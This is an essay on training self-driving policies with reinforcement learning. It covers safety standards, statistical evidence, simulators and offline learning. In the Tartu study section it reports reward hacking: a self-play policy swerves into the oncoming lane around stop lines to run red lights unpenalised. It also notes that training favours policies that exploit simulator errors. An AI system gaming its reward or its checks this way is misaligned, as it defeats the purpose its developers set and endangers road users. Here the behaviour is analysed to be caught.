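Under all of these norms, manufacturers look for hazards and reduce the risk before exposing the public to the vehicle. An agent that discovers hazards by encountering them reverses that order, and its learning exposes anyone nearby to those hazards.

Conventional development also involves discovering hazards on the road. Manufacturers following ISO 21448 look for unknown hazardous scenarios partly by driving in traffic, and a prototype may meet one before anybody has analysed it. But during a validation drive, the car behaves as well as it can, and the unusual events come from its surroundings. An exploring car also takes unusual actions itself, so it can create a hazardous scenario on a quiet road where a validation drive would have found nothing.

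Exploration can change the ratings in an ISO 26262 analysis. Suppose engineers are assessing a brake failure while a car is close behind a lorry. They rate severity S3 and controllability C3, and they rate exposure E2 because they assume a sensibly driven car spends less than 1 percent of its time that close. The ratings sum to 8, which gives ASIL B. An agent that is testing how closely it can follow might spend more than 10 percent of its time there, which would raise exposure to E4 and the rating for the same brake failure to ASIL D.

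The conflict is much smaller where the agent can't injure anyone. ISO 26262 counts injury to people as harm but not damage to property, so an empty car crashing on a closed track is expensive but not a hazard in the standard's terms. Starting with a reasonable policy and a narrow range of actions also helps, because developers can analyse the obvious dangers first and limit the agent's exploration to actions that avoid them. The conflict is harder to avoid when the agent must learn a skill that involves other people, such as judging how real cyclists react to being overtaken.

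### A reward in place of a specification

ISO 26262 has engineers start with a safety goal, such as preventing unintended steering, and break it down into requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. An assessor should be able to trace any requirement to the part of the design that implements it and the test that checks it, and to trace any piece of software back to the requirement it implements.

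In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out that the standard assumes developers can specify a component's behaviour and verify each refinement against the specification. Machine learning replaces that specification with a set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Some tasks may not allow a complete specification at all. For example, nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, which is largely why developers train a network to recognise pedestrians.

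Salay and colleagues also see a problem with using one network for everything from camera images to steering commands, and they advise against it for safety-related functions. The standard is written for a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own job, so that engineers can assign requirements and analyse failures piece by piece. An end-to-end network may have no part whose job is to detect pedestrians. Kendall and colleagues' policy, which turned images into steering and speed commands, was close to an end-to-end design.

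Reinforcement learning specifies the required behaviour even less directly than supervised learning does. Supervised examples contain the right answer for particular situations, while a reward only scores what happened. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed and included no term for lane position, so the car learned to stay in its lane only because the reward stopped when the driver took over. The requirement to keep to the lane existed only in the driver's judgement, and a driver with different habits would have trained a somewhat different policy.

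Rewards can also contain safety decisions that nobody consciously made. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gains 2 extra points for overtaking sooner and loses 1,000 for a collision. The best policy for that reward overtakes early whenever the estimated added chance of a collision is below 1 in 500. A safety engineer would never accept that threshold as a requirement, but a developer can set it unintentionally by choosing the two point values. The reward also doesn't specify how the agent should estimate the chance of a collision.

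A learned policy can still be checked. Engineers can test a car against a requirement such as "leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist", however the car learned to drive. Salay and colleagues suggest using such partial specifications, which state properties that the output must have without defining the whole behaviour. These requirements supply much of what a reward lacks, but testing covers only a sample of situations. In conventional software, an assessor can trace requirements to the code, which gives some reason to expect sensible behaviour between the tested cases, but requirements can't be traced to the internal parts of a neural network.

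The UN rules are easier to reconcile with this than ISO 26262, because they are neutral about technology and rely on the safety case. Regulators still have doubts about single-network driving. In a paper of 3 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed examining whether such systems need their own requirements. It was concerned that their decisions are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. The proposal sets out how to discuss the issue and contains no new rule yet. Its concerns apply equally to networks trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning.

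### What a clean record proves, and for which car

If specifications and code reviews say little about a learned policy, a developer might hope to prove its safety by driving it a long way. Suppose a car covers N kilometres without a particular kind of event, such as a fatal crash. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of such a clean record is

P(no events) = e^(−λN)

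The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λN) to 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the figure of one takeover every 83 metres for Kendall and colleagues' 250-metre test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. Americans were suffering about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car does no worse, its developers would need

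3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Less serious events take less driving because they are more common. For reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in about two months.

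All of this assumes one car whose behaviour stays the same. Now suppose that the fleet drives its 275 million miles without a death, but the developers keep updating the policy. The strict bound for the final version counts only the miles which that version drove:

| How the 275 million miles were driven | Miles by the final version | Upper bound for the final version, deaths per 100 million miles |
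|---|---|---|
| One unchanged version | 275 million | 1.09 |
| 10 versions, equal shares | 27.5 million | 10.9 |
| 100 versions, equal shares | 2.75 million | 109 |
| An update every 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 300,000 |

The last row doesn't mean that the car is that dangerous, only that the final version's own record could not rule it out.

Together, the earlier miles still put an upper limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on the average death rate of all the versions, weighted by distance. That average is evidence about learning risk, the risk that people sharing the road with the fleet faced while the policy was changing. Passengers of the released car, however, need to know the risk of the last version.

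Miles driven by earlier versions can count towards the final version only if developers show separately that no update made the car more dangerous. All 275 million miles would then count, since the final version's rate could be no higher than the average. Developers can argue that each version is probably better than the one before, but training doesn't guarantee steady improvement, as the decline of Li and colleagues' stripped-down learner showed. For events as rare as fatal crashes, evidence that an update did no damage is nearly as hard to get as the original miles.

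If developers could prove that a new policy behaves exactly like the old one in all but 1 percent of driving, they could test only the changed situations. Driving about 2.75 million miles in those situations without a death would limit their contribution to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of ordinary driving. The same reasoning makes small software changes practical in conventional engineering. With a neural network, however, it is difficult to prove that behavior in the other 99 percent of driving stayed the same.

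ISO 26262 applies a version of the same arithmetic when a manufacturer uses a component's service history in place of some development evidence, which the standard calls a proven-in-use argument. For ASIL D, this takes about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, at a more lenient confidence level of 70 percent. The component has to be essentially the same as the one in the service record, and any change to it needs its own analysis, so a policy that changes between drives could hardly ever qualify.

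Developers can compare versions faster by using indicators based on events that happen more often than crashes. A European Commission paper of October 2026 tested such indicators on recordings from a large American study of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Developers could collect thousands of these measurements from a new version in a day.

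These indicators are probably the best hope of evaluating frequent updates on the road, but reinforcement learning makes them less trustworthy. The link between short gaps and crashes comes from human drivers, who follow too closely for reasons that may not apply to an agent. Lu and colleagues reduced the agent's reward when the car came within a metre of something. An agent trained on this reward could keep excellent gaps and still crash for other reasons. Developers would need to use indicators that the agent was not trained on and check that they also predict the agent's crashes.

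### The rules for a car that is still learning

Someone developing a learning car could object that much of this does not apply to a prototype. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 all cover systems in series production vehicles, whereas a prototype with a learning agent on board is a development tool that nobody claims is finished. On this view, the product standards apply to the final policy, and the rules for road tests protect people in the meantime.

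The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 does not govern the test operation of highly automated vehicles, according to a presentation on test permits from the Flemish Government (2024). National or regional rules apply instead, and only a few EU countries have specific ones. The UN rules do cover development to some extent. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists the safety management system under which the manufacturer developed the driving system as part of the UN's global technical regulation. An auditor could therefore ask how a company controlled the risks of training. But the audit supports the approval of a product, so a research group that never sells a car may never face one.

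Most guidance on road testing concentrates on the safety driver. SAE J3018, from the engineering organisation SAE International, covers prototypes with a trained person on board and is voluntary unless an authority requires it. It deals with choosing and training drivers, limiting their workload and fatigue, and moving from easier to harder test conditions. These measures are sensible responses to the failings the NTSB found at Uber, but they protect the public only as long as the driver can catch the car's mistakes.

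Permits add some checks from outside the company. At the time of the Tempe crash, Arizona required no application for tests like Uber's. The NTSB later recommended that the state require one, including a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. California already had a permit system. Under its 2018 regulations, a company testing with a driver on board first had to test its vehicles under controlled conditions and conclude that they were safe enough for public roads. It also needed a training programme for its drivers and 5 million dollars of insurance or equivalent cover, and had to report collisions within ten days and disengagements every year. Since 2021, Germany's road traffic act has provided for permits to test automated driving systems still in development, under continuous supervision.

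A prior test under controlled conditions comes closest to what the product standards require, but it loses value fastest when the agent keeps learning. If the company tests a policy on Monday and judges it safe enough, several days of learning on the road will have replaced it with a different policy by Friday. The permit is still valid because it is tied to the company, its vehicles and its drivers, not to a set of network parameters.

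The British guidance deals with changing software most directly. The UK Department for Transport's *The Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2015), a voluntary code of practice, called for testers to record which software version each vehicle was running and to test every revision thoroughly before using it in public, normally on the bench or in simulation and then on a closed track or private road. A later edition also called for a safety case for the trial, with a shortened version for the public.

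The code was written for engineers who install new software between drives, and it has no separate provision for a policy that changes itself. Applied literally, though, it would rule out updating a policy during a drive on a public road, since each update is an untested revision. J3018 and the California permit conditions contain no comparable restriction, so a company could let its agent learn in traffic and still meet their main conditions, provided that a qualified driver was watching.

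The British condition would still allow reinforcement learning in batches. A car could drive with a fixed policy, and a developer could use the recordings to train a new policy elsewhere and test it off the road before installing it. An off-policy method can learn this way, but much more slowly. If each revision needed a day of testing, the ten rounds of updates between Kendall and colleagues' 11 episodes would take two working weeks instead of a quarter of an hour.

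## Moving the mistakes into simulation

Letting a car update its driving policy in traffic endangers people, but requiring it to pass an off-road test after every update slows learning. Most researchers therefore train the agent in a simulator, where bad driving by early policies harms nobody. At the end of training, developers still have to show that what the agent learned in simulation works on real roads.

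### One pass through the loop

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used about as simple a set-up as the method allows. Their scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, the simulator placed up to 64 vehicles where real ones had started and gave each the goal of reaching the place its real counterpart had reached nine seconds later.

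An agent receives a list of numbers describing its own state and goal, up to 200 points of road outline within 50 metres, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. It picks one of 91 actions, each combining an acceleration with a steering angle. The simulator moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second, using a simple formula for how a car turns, and checks whether any vehicle has touched another or the road edge. Then it calculates the reward:

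r = 1.0 × [goal reached] − 0.75 × [collided] − 0.75 × [left the road]

Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) explains that PPO limits each change by removing the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 10 or 20 percent from its old value. Because PPO is an on-policy method, it constantly needs new driving data. Collecting that data with a real car would be ruinous, but a simulator can supply as much as PPO needs.

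At first, the agents crashed into each other and the road edges. After a day of training on one graphics processor (GPU), they reached their goals 99.8 percent of the time in 10,000 scenes not used in training. On average, 0.44 percent of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31 percent left the road.

The reward is flawed, though, because it can favour colliding over stopping. A collision didn't end the episode, so an agent that was penalised for one collision and then reached its goal still earned a net 0.25 points, ignoring discounting, while an agent that stopped short to avoid the collision earned nothing. The low collision rate suggests that the agents seldom had to choose between avoiding a collision and reaching the goal.

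### Boxes, reconstructed streets and generated ones

Cornelisse and colleagues used an object-level simulator, which represents traffic as boxes moving on a map, without rendering images. The open-source PufferDrive and Apple's Gigaflow work the same way. The advantage is speed. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) measured PufferDrive at 745,000 agent steps per second on a single server GPU. At ten steps per second of driving, that is more than 20 hours of driving experience every second. The paper puts simulators that render camera images, such as the widely used open-source CARLA, at tens of frames per second.

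PufferDrive gets some of its speed by omitting parts of real traffic. According to Wu and colleagues, it has one type of road user and no traffic signals. Their own simulator, TerraZero, adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to real maps, and models trucks with their own tyre forces. Wu and colleagues work for Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

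Object-level simulators give the agent exact positions and speeds, which, according to *Pictura* (2026), "very few to no on-board sensors can supply". A policy trained this way has never had to deal with a pedestrian that the sensors failed to detect.

Sensor-level reconstruction starts with recordings of real streets. 3D Gaussian splatting fits very many soft-edged coloured blobs to the recorded images, so that a computer can draw the street from positions the camera never occupied. RAD, a 2025 method from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, trains a camera-based policy by reinforcement learning in streets rebuilt this way. Its developers reported a collision rate about a third that of policies trained by imitation. The other road users in RAD's scenes replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, which was also a weakness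 of Lu and colleagues' tests.

The blobs are reliable only where a camera recorded the scene. Waymo says such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because an exploring agent often leaves the recorded route, and the images get worse where it makes the mistakes it should learn from.

A generative world model avoids this by generating the missing views. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of video to produce what the sensors would record next, given the car's action. Waymo trains its driving system in two learning loops, one of which uses simulation. In February 2026, it announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange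 the other road users or add snow by typing a request. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a vehicle going the wrong way.

Generative simulators are attractive mainly because they can produce scenes nobody has recorded, but the lack of a recording also makes those scenes hard to check. Engineers can compare a reconstructed street with the original recording, but they may have no lidar recording of an elephant on a road to compare with a simulated one. Waymo's announcement shows many such scenes but includes no measurement of how closely its car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on a real road.

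### Gigaflow and self-play

In self-play, the other road users are copies of the policy being trained. They improve as the policy improves, so the agent gets harder problems without anyone having to write them.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took training in simulation further than any earlier work. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by one network. Every road user has its own size, goal and reward weights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic. Each road user observes its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their goals or weights, so it has to allow for unexpected behaviour. Up to 5 percent of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason.

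The reward function rewards reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and penalizes collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. The agents learned without any human driving data.

The eight training maps contain only 136 kilometres of road, which Gigaflow stretches and mirrors for variety. It simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour on eight GPUs. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the stated rate of less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, a run costs less than 8,000 dollars. After the first 3 million kilometres, the agents still couldn't reliably merge into a single open lane, so having them learn this on public roads would have been unacceptable.

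The finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with an American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak because they tested the policy in their own simulator, with less random disturbance and more frequent control decisions than in training, and with every road user set to prioritise safety. The human figure also depends heavily on where people drive and what counts as a crash. For San Francisco, they cite one crash per 24,800 kilometres.

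Tests in other people's simulators are better evidence. Without further training, the policy beat the previous best systems on the established benchmarks CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, which starts from recorded American traffic and moves the other cars by a simple rule, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision. The benchmarks gave the policy unfamiliar maps and traffic, but they are still simulations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can claim the method works in the physical world until someone has transferred a policy there.

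### How far a simulator's errors can spread

A simulator as fast as Gigaflow solves the problem of too few miles. At its training speed, Gigaflow would simulate 275 million miles in about 62 hours, while Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would need twelve and a half years to drive them. The rule of three would then give a tight upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes in the simulator, but more simulated miles can't reduce the difference between the simulator and the road.

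A result called the simulation lemma limits how much that difference can matter. Kearns and Singh proved an early version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It concerns a policy's value, which Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, define for traffic over a horizon of H steps. With no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, a common form of the lemma is

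|V_road(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ Hρ + εH(H − 1)/2

Here ρ is the largest error in the reward at any step. The model error, ε, is the largest difference between the road and the simulator in the probability of any set of outcomes at the next step, after the same action in the same situation.

Suppose the same drive starts on the road and in the simulator. At each step, the chance that the two diverge is at most ε, so the chance that they have diverged after t steps is at most tε. The lemma's bound uses the largest possible loss after they diverge, one point of reward per step, so adding up tε over every step of the drive gives the second term. The first term adds up the reward errors, which occur even if the simulated motion is perfect.

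The same argument limits the difference in the probability of a collision during the drive to 1 − (1 − ε)^H. Suppose that the reward is exact, the car acts ten times a second and ε is 0.001:

| Length of drive | Steps | Largest possible error in value | As a share of the maximum value | Largest possible error in collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10 percentage points |
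| 30 seconds | 300 | 45 | 15% | 26 percentage points |
| 60 seconds | 600 | 180 | 30% | 45 percentage points |

Even for a simulator that is right 99.9 percent of the time, the simulation lemma guarantees almost nothing about collisions over a minute of driving. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the possible error in value.

To support a claim about crashes at the human rate, the simulator would have to be far better. At 50 km/h, 829,000 kilometres is about 600 million steps of a tenth of a second. The lemma can therefore rule out an extra crash rate as large as the human one only if ε, the simulator's chance of going wrong at each step, is below one in 600 million.

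Real simulators probably do better than the lemma suggests, because it assumes every error could cause the worst outcome. A simulated lorry 2 centimetres too far to the left will rarely matter. But engineers can't measure ε on a road, because the same situation never occurs twice, so they can't show that the remaining errors are small enough.

Training also tends to select policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. It tries a very large number of policies and keeps those that score well in simulation. Some score well because they drive well, and others because errors in the simulator inflate their scores. The selected policy's simulated score therefore tends to be too high.

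Gigaflow's developers found many errors of the opposite kind, which hurt the agent. Once the agents drove well, rare software bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and road departures. Some departures were due to gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes in the map files. The developers watched videos of the failures, fixed the bugs and trained again. This works well for errors that cause crashes, but developers have no reason to review the video when an error helps the agent, because the result looks like good driving.

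### The Tartu study

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to deploy a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach in a modified version of PufferDrive. So far they have reported only simulation results.

Sisask and colleagues trained two small networks, a Deep Sets model and a Transformer, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of drivable lanes. Each network trained for eight to ten days on a single GPU. Each episode takes place in a square 200 metres across and lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds. The simulator places 32 agents in the square, at least 15 metres apart and ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

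They then tested both in CARLA:

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets driving score | Transformer driving score | Gigaflow driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty factor for violations. On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed 84 percent of the distance on average, and Gigaflow completed 97 percent. Their penalty factors differed more, at 0.41 for the Transformer and 0.95 for Gigaflow. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, so most of the gap comes from breaking rules and leaving the road or the route.

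The Tartu study differs from Gigaflow in several ways, so it isn't a clean test of whether Gigaflow's result can be repeated. Its networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and its Transformer trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, whereas the Tartu policies had never driven on any of them. The study is more useful for its account of what went wrong.

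Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. They attributed about 84 percent of them to a difference in how the training and test simulators define a violation. Their own simulator, where the policy was trained, penalises a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA, where it was tested, also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes.

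The other 16 percent were reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward by satisfying the formula while defeating its purpose. In the Tartu simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and pass the red light without a penalty, so its own simulator would have recorded no red-light violation. In the terms of the simulation lemma, the reward error is zero almost everywhere but large in one small set of states, and training taught the policy to enter those states.

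Moving training into simulation does not solve reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 as a separate problem from the danger of exploring. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for running red lights. They were surprised that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, since as far as they could tell its lights and penalties worked in much the same way as their own.

Gigaflow's developers dealt with another weakness in the reward. Because of discounting, an agent facing a long enough red light can gain more reward by running it than by waiting. The developers therefore capped simulated red lights at ten seconds, and they report that the agents also wait at the much longer lights in benchmarks. The reward still favours running a long red light, but the agents never encountered one in training, so they could not learn this from experience.

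The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues didn't penalize the car for crossing either kind of line. In most of 117 stop-sign violations, the car either had no other vehicle to give way to or stopped in the wrong place. In 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

They also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 percent the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the yield lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one case. The agents had learned their own way of avoiding each other, which works because the same policy drives both cars. A human driver on the main road expects to go first and may not brake in time for a car that pulls out.

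*SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. The paper adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. That would probably help at the yield line, but it gives up some of the independence from human data that makes self-play attractive.

Pedestrians can't rely on conventions learned in simulation either. When a pedestrian walked over a crosswalk on a fixed path, the policy stopped in 14 percent of 64 scenarios, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent, and drove across in front in the remaining 15 percent.

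### Varying the simulator on purpose

If developers can't make a simulator exact, they can still keep the policy from relying on the simulator's details. Domain randomisation changes the simulator from one episode to the next, so the policy has to work in many slightly different worlds. Developers hope the real world will be close enough to one of them.

In the Tartu study, policies moved from PufferDrive to CARLA at first steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. PufferDrive turns a steering command into movement very directly, while CARLA models the car in more detail. Sisask and colleagues then multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, drawn separately for each vehicle. Because the policy couldn't observe these factors, it had to learn to steer in a way that tolerates some error, and it could then drive in CARLA.

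They had already found that agents took sharp bends faster than any real car could, because the simulator allowed it. To prevent this, they limited the tyres' grip, and they varied that limit and hid it from the agents as well. Gigaflow varies steering and throttle response too, but gives the agent the values. An agent given these values can adapt its driving to each vehicle, but someone then has to supply the right values for the real car.

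Randomisation usually aims for a good average over all the variants:

J(π) = E[ V_ξ(π) ]

ξ stands for one setting of the simulator, and E averages over all of them. As with the average return of a policy, this can hide a disaster. A policy that drives perfectly with 98 percent of steering factors and always crashes with the other 2 percent has an average crash rate of only 2 percent. If the real car has one of those unlucky factors, it crashes every time.

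Picking traffic scenes uniformly at random also wastes much of the computing, according to Koprulu and colleagues, because many scenes are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. When they favoured scenes that the agent solved only some of the time or that scored high on similar measures, the agent reached a 99 percent success rate a billion steps earlier, in 77 percent less time.

A wider range of steering factors would not have revealed the gap beside the stop line, because every variant contained it. Randomisation protects only against errors in the quantities that developers thought to vary. Other errors stay the same throughout training, and the policy can come to depend on them.

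### From boxes to camera images

Sisask and colleagues assume that the car knows exactly where everything is. They consider this realistic for the map of a single city, but not for other road users, because walls can hide them and detectors can miss them. Two projects from 2026 try to adapt self-play policies to camera input without retraining them from scratch.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, separate learning to drive from learning to see. They first trained a policy on exact positions in TerraZero, over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, and froze it. A second network then learned to turn camera images into the internal signals that the frozen policy expects. For this they used 1.83 million recorded images, each paired with the true positions of everything in the scene. One part of the training objective is

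L = KL( π_T(·|o) ‖ π_S(·|I) )

π_T gives the action probabilities of the original policy when it receives the exact positions o, and π_S gives those of the camera version when it receives the image I. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when the camera version gives a low probability to an action that the original would probably choose. A second part makes the network treat two scenes as similar when the original policy does.

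In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) add an intermediate stage. They extended PufferDrive to draw the world from the driver's viewpoint as plain boxes and strips, at about 50,000 agent steps per second. A camera-based student drives in this world, and a teacher with exact positions shows what it would have done in each situation the student gets into, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that processes images, on real images.

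Neither method has an untrained policy drive on a real road. The real images come from recordings, and the bad driving happens in a simulation that represents objects as boxes. But most of the recordings come from cars driven normally, so the vision network has few training examples of the view from a car that is already half off the road.

Both teams tested their policies in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting. Rowe and colleagues' best policy averaged 38.5 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the best policy they tested that had learned from human driving. The self-play policy completed only half of each route on average, and it scored 21.6 on the hardest group of scenes, where one of the policies trained on human driving scored 32.5. Self-play can therefore match imitation's average score on this test, but neither is close to ready for real streets.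 Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA and list transfer to real roads and safety guarantees among the open problems.

### When simulation counts as evidence

A bad simulator used for training produces a bad policy, which a good test can still catch. But if the test itself relies on a bad simulator, it can make a bad policy look good, so regulators concentrate on simulators whose results a manufacturer submits as evidence.

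UN guidance on testing automated vehicles and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 take a similar approach. They call all the models and software that produce a simulated result a virtual toolchain. The manufacturer has to provide evidence on five properties: what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill people need to use it, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operational design domain. The evidence includes checks of the software, comparisons with physical tests, and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

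These demands are sensible, but checks based on several of them could miss the gap at the Tartu stop line. A code check would find no error, because the software did what its programmers intended. A comparison of simulated and real braking distances would also show no problem. To find the gap, an assessor would have to ask whether the simulator is suitable for testing whether a car obeys traffic lights, and think of a car that drives around the stop line.

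Engineers normally compare a simulator with physical tests of ordinary driving, but the simulator has to be accurate in the situations that the particular learned policy gets into. Those situations may change after further training. Manufacturers would do better to run the same policy in the simulator and on a track, and to repeat at least part of the comparison after every update.

A sceptic can object that none of this helps much if a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator. Any flaw it has learned to exploit is also present in the test, so a million clean runs may show only that the exploit works. The Tartu policy, for example, drove round the ends of stop lines. If Sisask and colleagues had tested for red-light violations only with those lines, they would have missed every such case.

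The researchers found the problem by testing in a different simulator. Such tests take some care, because a second simulator has its own definitions and bugs. About five in six of the violations that CARLA reported came from its stricter rule, and the researchers had to watch the recordings to tell those apart from the dangerous ones. The benchmarks also have different standards for good driving. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA's penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as for hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score ignores red lights.

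A second simulator can also share flaws with the first. Gigaflow learned on altered CARLA maps before its test in CARLA, so an error in those maps could have affected both training and testing. Its success in nuPlan and Waymax, which use maps of real cities, is therefore more convincing.

Physical tests don't have this weakness, and a modest number is enough to catch a common exploit. A policy that goes round the stop line at one red light in ten would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 red lights on a closed track without being caught. An exploit that appears once in a million junctions is far too rare to find on a track, so developers must again rely on simulation.

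Flaws are hardest to find when all the available simulators share them. One such flaw is that simulated drivers follow a fixed rule, repeat a recording or run a learned policy, whereas a real driver decides whether to let an unfamiliar car go first. Recordings of real traffic contain such decisions, which is one attraction of offline reinforcement learning.

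## Learning from recorded driving instead of new trials

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, and the policy controls no vehicle until training is over. Kendall and colleagues' car stored records of the same form, but it kept adding new ones as it learned. Recordings of human driving contain no rewards, so developers calculate them afterwards, for instance from the distance to the nearest vehicle.

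Training on recorded driving puts nobody in new danger, because the learning policy drives no distance. It adds nothing to the sum of expected harm over training, however often developers repeat the training. The people who drove the recorded trips took ordinary traffic risks, but none of them was exploring. But the learner can badly misjudge actions missing from the recordings, and its developers have trouble finding out how well it drives before they let it drive.

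### Why the critic overrates actions that nobody took

A set of recordings might show drivers coming up behind a slow lorry. Some brake and some change lanes, but nobody squeezes past on the verge. The critic estimates the value of the action before this moment by adding the recorded reward to the discounted value of the policy's next action. If that next action is to squeeze past, the critic must estimate its value without any recorded example. Because the critic is a neural network, it will still output a number, which may be far too high.

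Training then moves the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest, which favours those it has overrated. In the next round, the inflated value becomes part of the target for the preceding action, so the error spreads to earlier actions in the recording. A car learning on the road would sooner or later try to squeeze past, scrape the lorry and lower its estimate of that action's value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an offline learner can't try the action, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

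This can happen even when the errors are unbiased. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 5 points, and the critic's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1. If every later decision adds the same 3.1 points of error and the discount factor is 0.9, the critic's estimate for the first action will be about 28 points too high.

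Kumar and colleagues measured this overestimation on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. A common precaution is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate. With two critics, the estimates still exceeded the true returns by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion points on three sets of recordings. With twenty, they exceeded the true returns by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

### Conservative Q-learning

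Kumar and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the critic's training. In its most common form, the critic minimises

α · E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼β} Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′)))² ]

The second half is the ordinary learning relation as a squared error, averaged over the recorded steps. The first half is the penalty, averaged over the recorded states. Its log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is large when any action, recorded or not, has a high value. The term after the minus sign is the average value of the actions taken by β, the policy that produced the recordings. Minimising the difference lowers the highest values and raises the values of recorded actions. The weight α (alpha) sets the strength of the penalty.

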